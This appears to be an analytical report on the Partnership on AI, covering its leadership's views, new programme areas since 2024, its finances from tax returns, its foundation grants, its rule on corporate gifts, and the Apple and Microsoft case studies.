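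Finlay argued that AI companies should disclose their mistakes, as a culture of safety in other fields depends on openness. They now do much of their research in private, and problems often appear only after people start using a system. If companies report those problems, others can avoid repeating them. Finlay pointed to the incident database that PAI had helped create, and suggested that very large models might need disclosure rules like those in financial services.

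The case studies only partly meet this standard. OpenAI described withdrawing a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate, then releasing its image detector more cautiously. Leibowicz and Cardona singled out this account as the kind of honest reflection they wanted in all future cases. The risk of lawsuits and bad publicity gives companies reason to keep quiet about worse failures, and PAI can offer little to outweigh it.

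Finlay objects to the idea that AI will inevitably take people's jobs. She said employers, labour organisations and policymakers can choose how to develop and use it. In its research, PAI found that workers liked systems that gave them more room to be creative and make decisions, and disliked systems that monitored them or reduced their work to repetitive tasks. Finlay advised employers to try AI on a small scale and listen to their workers before counting on savings.

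She is right that employers have choices, but many may still choose to cut jobs, particularly if their competitors do. Her most persuasive point for a sceptical employer is that many AI systems fail because nobody has thought through what it means to introduce them into a workplace.

### New areas since 2024

Finlay also said in the interview that companies "feel alone" as they try to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. PAI has since paid more attention to companies that use AI but do not develop it. It began an initiative on AI in large organisations in April 2025, set up a steering committee for it and published a report on the difficulties these organisations face. In February 2026 it announced a forum on the subject with JPMorganChase, before an international AI summit in India. This work gives PAI a much larger pool of potential members.

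In AI and Human Connection, PAI takes its synthetic media work in a new direction, asking how AI affects trust and relationships between people, including when AI systems seem like people. According to TikTok (2025), the company joined the steering committees for this area and for enterprise AI in 2025 and became a sponsor of PAI.

PAI set up a philanthropy committee in 2024 to help foundations and nonprofits use AI and decide what to support. In 2025 it published three reports on the capabilities of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, and the problems they pose for international governance. PAI says it also created a European steering committee and the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers who advise on the independence and quality of its work.

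PAI has kept working on inclusive research through these changes. In April 2025 it published guidance on how developers can work with the people their systems affect, and in 2026 its website still listed Inclusive Research & Design as one of eight areas.

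## Where the money comes from

PAI spent between $8.0 million and $8.5 million a year from 2020 to 2024, but its revenue varied much more. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the figures below from PAI's Forms 990, the public returns that US tax-exempt organisations file each year. Net assets are what PAI owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Surplus or deficit ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
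|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

As of June 2026, ProPublica had no 2025 tax return for PAI. PAI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so the next one may not appear until around the end of 2026.

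### Five years of deficits

PAI began running deficits in 2019, two years before Finlay took charge. It took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million in 2017 and 2018, but spent more than it received in each of the next five years. The deficits totaled $1.9 million over two years under Lyons and $5.4 million over three years under Finlay, when net assets fell from $12.0 million to $6.6 million. PAI had enough net assets to cover about 17 months of spending at the end of 2020, but only ten months at the end of 2023.

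The largest deficit came in 2021, when revenue fell by $1.7 million and spending hardly changed. Finlay became acting head that February, so she presumably inherited much of the year's budget. PAI also had no rental income in 2021, after receiving $416,000 the year before. Rental income resumed in 2022 and reached $523,000 in 2024. PAI paid $638,000 that year for office rent, utilities and cleaning, so it was probably subletting much of its space.

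Most of the spending goes on staff. In its return for 2020, the Partnership on AI reported 38 employees and $5.7 million in pay and benefits. By 2024 it had 28 employees, but pay and benefits had risen slightly to $5.8 million, about 70% of all spending. Finlay earned $286,000 in 2021, $355,000 in 2023 and $337,000 in 2024, not counting benefits. Lyons had earned $241,000 in 2020.

Accounting rules can make a nonprofit's revenue look more uneven than its actual income. A US nonprofit normally records an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. A three-year grant of $750,000 therefore adds the full amount to the first year's revenue and nothing to the next two. If the nonprofit spends the grant evenly over the three years, as the funder intended, it can report deficits in the second and third.

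This probably happened with PAI's early money. The founding companies' first grants covered several years, and PAI's revenue in 2017 and 2018 was more than four times its spending. PAI does not itemise the grants in its returns, so it is unclear how much it booked in advance, but doing so would be expected to produce large early surpluses followed by deficits, as happened here.

The same effect may have contributed to the drop in 2021. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a two-and-a-half-year grant of $800,000 made in 2020. Ford Foundation's *To ensure workers have a voice in influencing artificial intelligence progress* reports another $200,000, approved in December 2020, for PAI's work on sharing the economic gains from AI. If PAI booked both grants in full in 2020, they and the missing rent would account for about $1.4 million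 of the $1.7 million fall. But PAI also lost seven companies between January 2020 and February 2021, and losing their yearly contributions could explain much of the drop.

Booking grants in advance is a less likely explanation for the recovery in 2024. Nonprofits usually classify grant money meant for future years as donor-restricted, and Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that its donor-restricted net assets fell from $1.0 million to zero during the year. Contributions rose by $2.5 million that year. Companies must have provided a good part of the increase, because they gave about $7.2 million, more than PAI received from all its donors in 2023.

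### Companies and foundations

Partnership on AI once described the yearly payments from its for-profit Partners as "charitable contributions in the form of membership dues". It has since dropped the mention of dues, but a company still has to pay to be a Partner.

Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2024) reports that 80% of that year's revenue came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources, probably mostly rent. For 2025, the organization reports 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy. It does not appear to have published a split for 2020 to 2023, and two years of figures are not enough to establish a longer trend.

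Companies probably gave PAI less in 2025 than in 2024. If they had given the same amount, philanthropy would have had to provide about $6.4 million, roughly five times as much as the year before. MacArthur and Ford together announced $900,000 for PAI in 2025, though other donors may have made large gifts. If total revenue was the same as in 2024, company contributions fell from $7.2 million to about $4.8 million.

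PAI's tax returns also give some idea of how much it depends on large donors. To pass the main test of public support, a charity must receive at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Gifts from any one company, private foundation or individual count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. For 2020 to 2024, that limit was about $700,000 per donor. PAI passed the test, with 52% of its support counting as public.

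But $15.0 million of the $33.3 million PAI received in contributions over those years was above the limit. PAI does not name the donors who exceeded it in the return or say how many there were. If there were ten, for example, they gave about $22 million in total, two thirds of all contributions. The founding companies are the obvious candidates, although MacArthur's grants of 2020 and 2022 would put it over the limit too.

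### The foundations' grants

Before Facebook became Meta in October 2021, the Partnership on AI listed six funders at the time: Luminate Group, the MacArthur Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, and the Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations. MacArthur and Ford have given again since. The table shows the larger grants with a published amount.

| Funder | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | $1,000,000 | 2017, for two years | General operations |
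| MacArthur | $800,000 | 2020, for two and a half years | General operations |
| Ford | $200,000 | 2020, for two years | AI and Shared Prosperity |
| MacArthur | $750,000 | 2022, for three years | General operations |
| Ford | $550,000 | $400,000 in 2023 and $150,000 in 2025 | Programme on openness and transparency in AI |
| Annie E. Casey | $250,000 | 2024 | Support for PAI |
| MacArthur | $750,000 | 2025, for just over three years | General operations |
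| Humanity AI | $500,000 | 2026 | Collaborative research and solutions |

The details of Ford's second grant come from the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Advancing Openness and Transparency in AI program*. The Casey grant appears in foundation filings compiled by Granted AI, a grants database.

Humanity AI is a fund of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists PAI among the first recipients, alongside the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both PAI Partners. Partnership on AI (2026) announced the grant on May 12. Humanity AI is a new funder for PAI, but some of its member foundations had funded PAI before.

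Foundations can fund particular projects. *Our Funding*, by the Partnership on AI (PAI), describes project grants for which PAI and the funder work together on "explicit outputs and outcomes". Ford used its 2020 grant this way, while MacArthur has mostly let PAI decide how to spend its money.

Foundation staff have also held nonprofit seats on PAI's board. Eric Sears of MacArthur was a director from 2017 and later vice-chair, and Lori McGlinchey, who directs Ford's technology programme, joined in 2024. Their presence makes the nonprofit side less dependent on the companies. But unlike a small rights group in a nonprofit seat, which has only its vote, foundations can influence PAI through both their grants and the board.

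### The rule on corporate gifts

The Partnership on AI (PAI) applies its main financial safeguard to money from companies. The funding it calls "primary corporate funding" is always general operating support, which pays for the organisation as a whole. PAI also classifies this money as charitable contributions, so companies are not supposed to receive goods or services in return.

The rule keeps a company from using its regular contribution to buy a study of its own product or to fund only the programmes it likes. This is valuable because a sponsor can most easily influence the questions and conclusions of a project when it pays for that project specifically. The rule also lets PAI move money to subjects that interest its corporate donors less.

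However, a company can still decide not to pay next year. PAI's staff know this, and they may avoid a subject or soften a criticism without anyone at a company asking them to. Corporate money equaled about 86% of PAI's spending in 2024. If 20 companies had split that evenly, each would have given around $360,000, and PAI could manage without any one of them. But the founders may well give much more than the average, and PAI would have to make severe cuts if several left at once. Baidu cited financial pressure when it left, so a company may stop paying even if it has no objection to PAI's work.

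Larger reserves or longer commitments would better protect PAI against the loss of a donor. It could withstand losing a major donor more easily in 2020, when its net assets covered 17 months of spending, than in 2024, when they covered about ten. A gift promised for three years would also be harder to withdraw after an unwelcome report than one renewed every year.

PAI also does not define "primary", so companies may be able to make additional gifts for a stated purpose. On its funding page, PAI omits the word and describes all charitable contributions from its corporate Partners as general operating support.

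### Apple's case study

A study involving Apple shows both the strengths and limits of the rule. *Eyes Off My Data*, by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, examines how companies can check their products for bias without exposing users' personal information. It uses the example of an Apple feature that lets people in some US states store an official ID on their iPhones. Apple wanted to know whether the feature worked less well for some demographic groups.

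Apple used a method called differentially private federated statistics. Each phone analyses its user's data, so Apple does not have to collect everyone's records on a central server. The system also adds random noise to the results, which makes it harder to trace them back to one person.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) paid for the whole study, including two online meetings of experts. PAI's *Funding Disclosure* states that Apple was a donor and that an Apple employee sat on PAI's board when the study first came out. It adds that Apple's regular contributions were not tied to any project. Since those contributions go into PAI's general funds, some of Apple's money may have helped pay for the study.

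Apple's information was probably more important than its money. PAI's *Premise of the Project* says that Apple supplied the details of the case and that PAI's researchers had weekly discussions with Apple staff who had worked on it. PAI's *How to Analyze Data While Preserving User Privacy* points out that this gave the experts a real system to discuss. But it also made PAI dependent on Apple's account of that system.

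The results were mixed for Apple. The experts found that the method protects privacy but is not enough on its own to deal with algorithmic bias, and does not remove all the risks of collecting demographic data, such as putting people in the wrong category. Villeneuve and colleagues noted that several of Apple's choices matched the experts' advice, including deleting the data after 90 days and asking users to opt in.

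PAI seems to have followed its rule here, and the disclosure gives readers enough to judge the financial connection. But the rule doesn't cover access, and Apple was free to refuse the researchers the access they needed. A company that expects criticism can decline to take part, so PAI is more likely to study systems that companies are comfortable showing it.

### Microsoft's gift

On December 4, 2024, PAI announced the SAIGE Fund, set up with a gift from Microsoft to pay for a new group of expert advisers. Partnership on AI (2024) said the group would "inform PAI's agenda-setting and impact". The gift honoured Horvitz, PAI's former chair. Natasha Crampton, who oversees responsible AI at Microsoft and sits on PAI's board, spoke for the company in the announcement.

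The money had a stated purpose, which is hard to reconcile with PAI's description of all corporate contributions as general operating support. PAI could say that this was not "primary" funding, or Microsoft may have expressed a wish without imposing a legal restriction. PAI reported no donor-restricted net assets at the end of that month, so either it had not yet booked the gift or it did not treat the purpose as binding.

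Partnership on AI (PAI) launched the SAIGE Council in 2025, with members including academics such as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. The council advises on PAI's new strategic plan, according to PAI's *SAIGE Council*. Because Finlay chairs it, the council is more a source of advice for PAI's management than an outside check on it.

Microsoft's gift helps pay for the council's advice on PAI's agenda. PAI named the donor and the purpose but did not publish the amount, so outsiders cannot tell how much the council depends on Microsoft. Nothing in PAI's announcements suggests that Microsoft chose the council's members or has any say over their advice.
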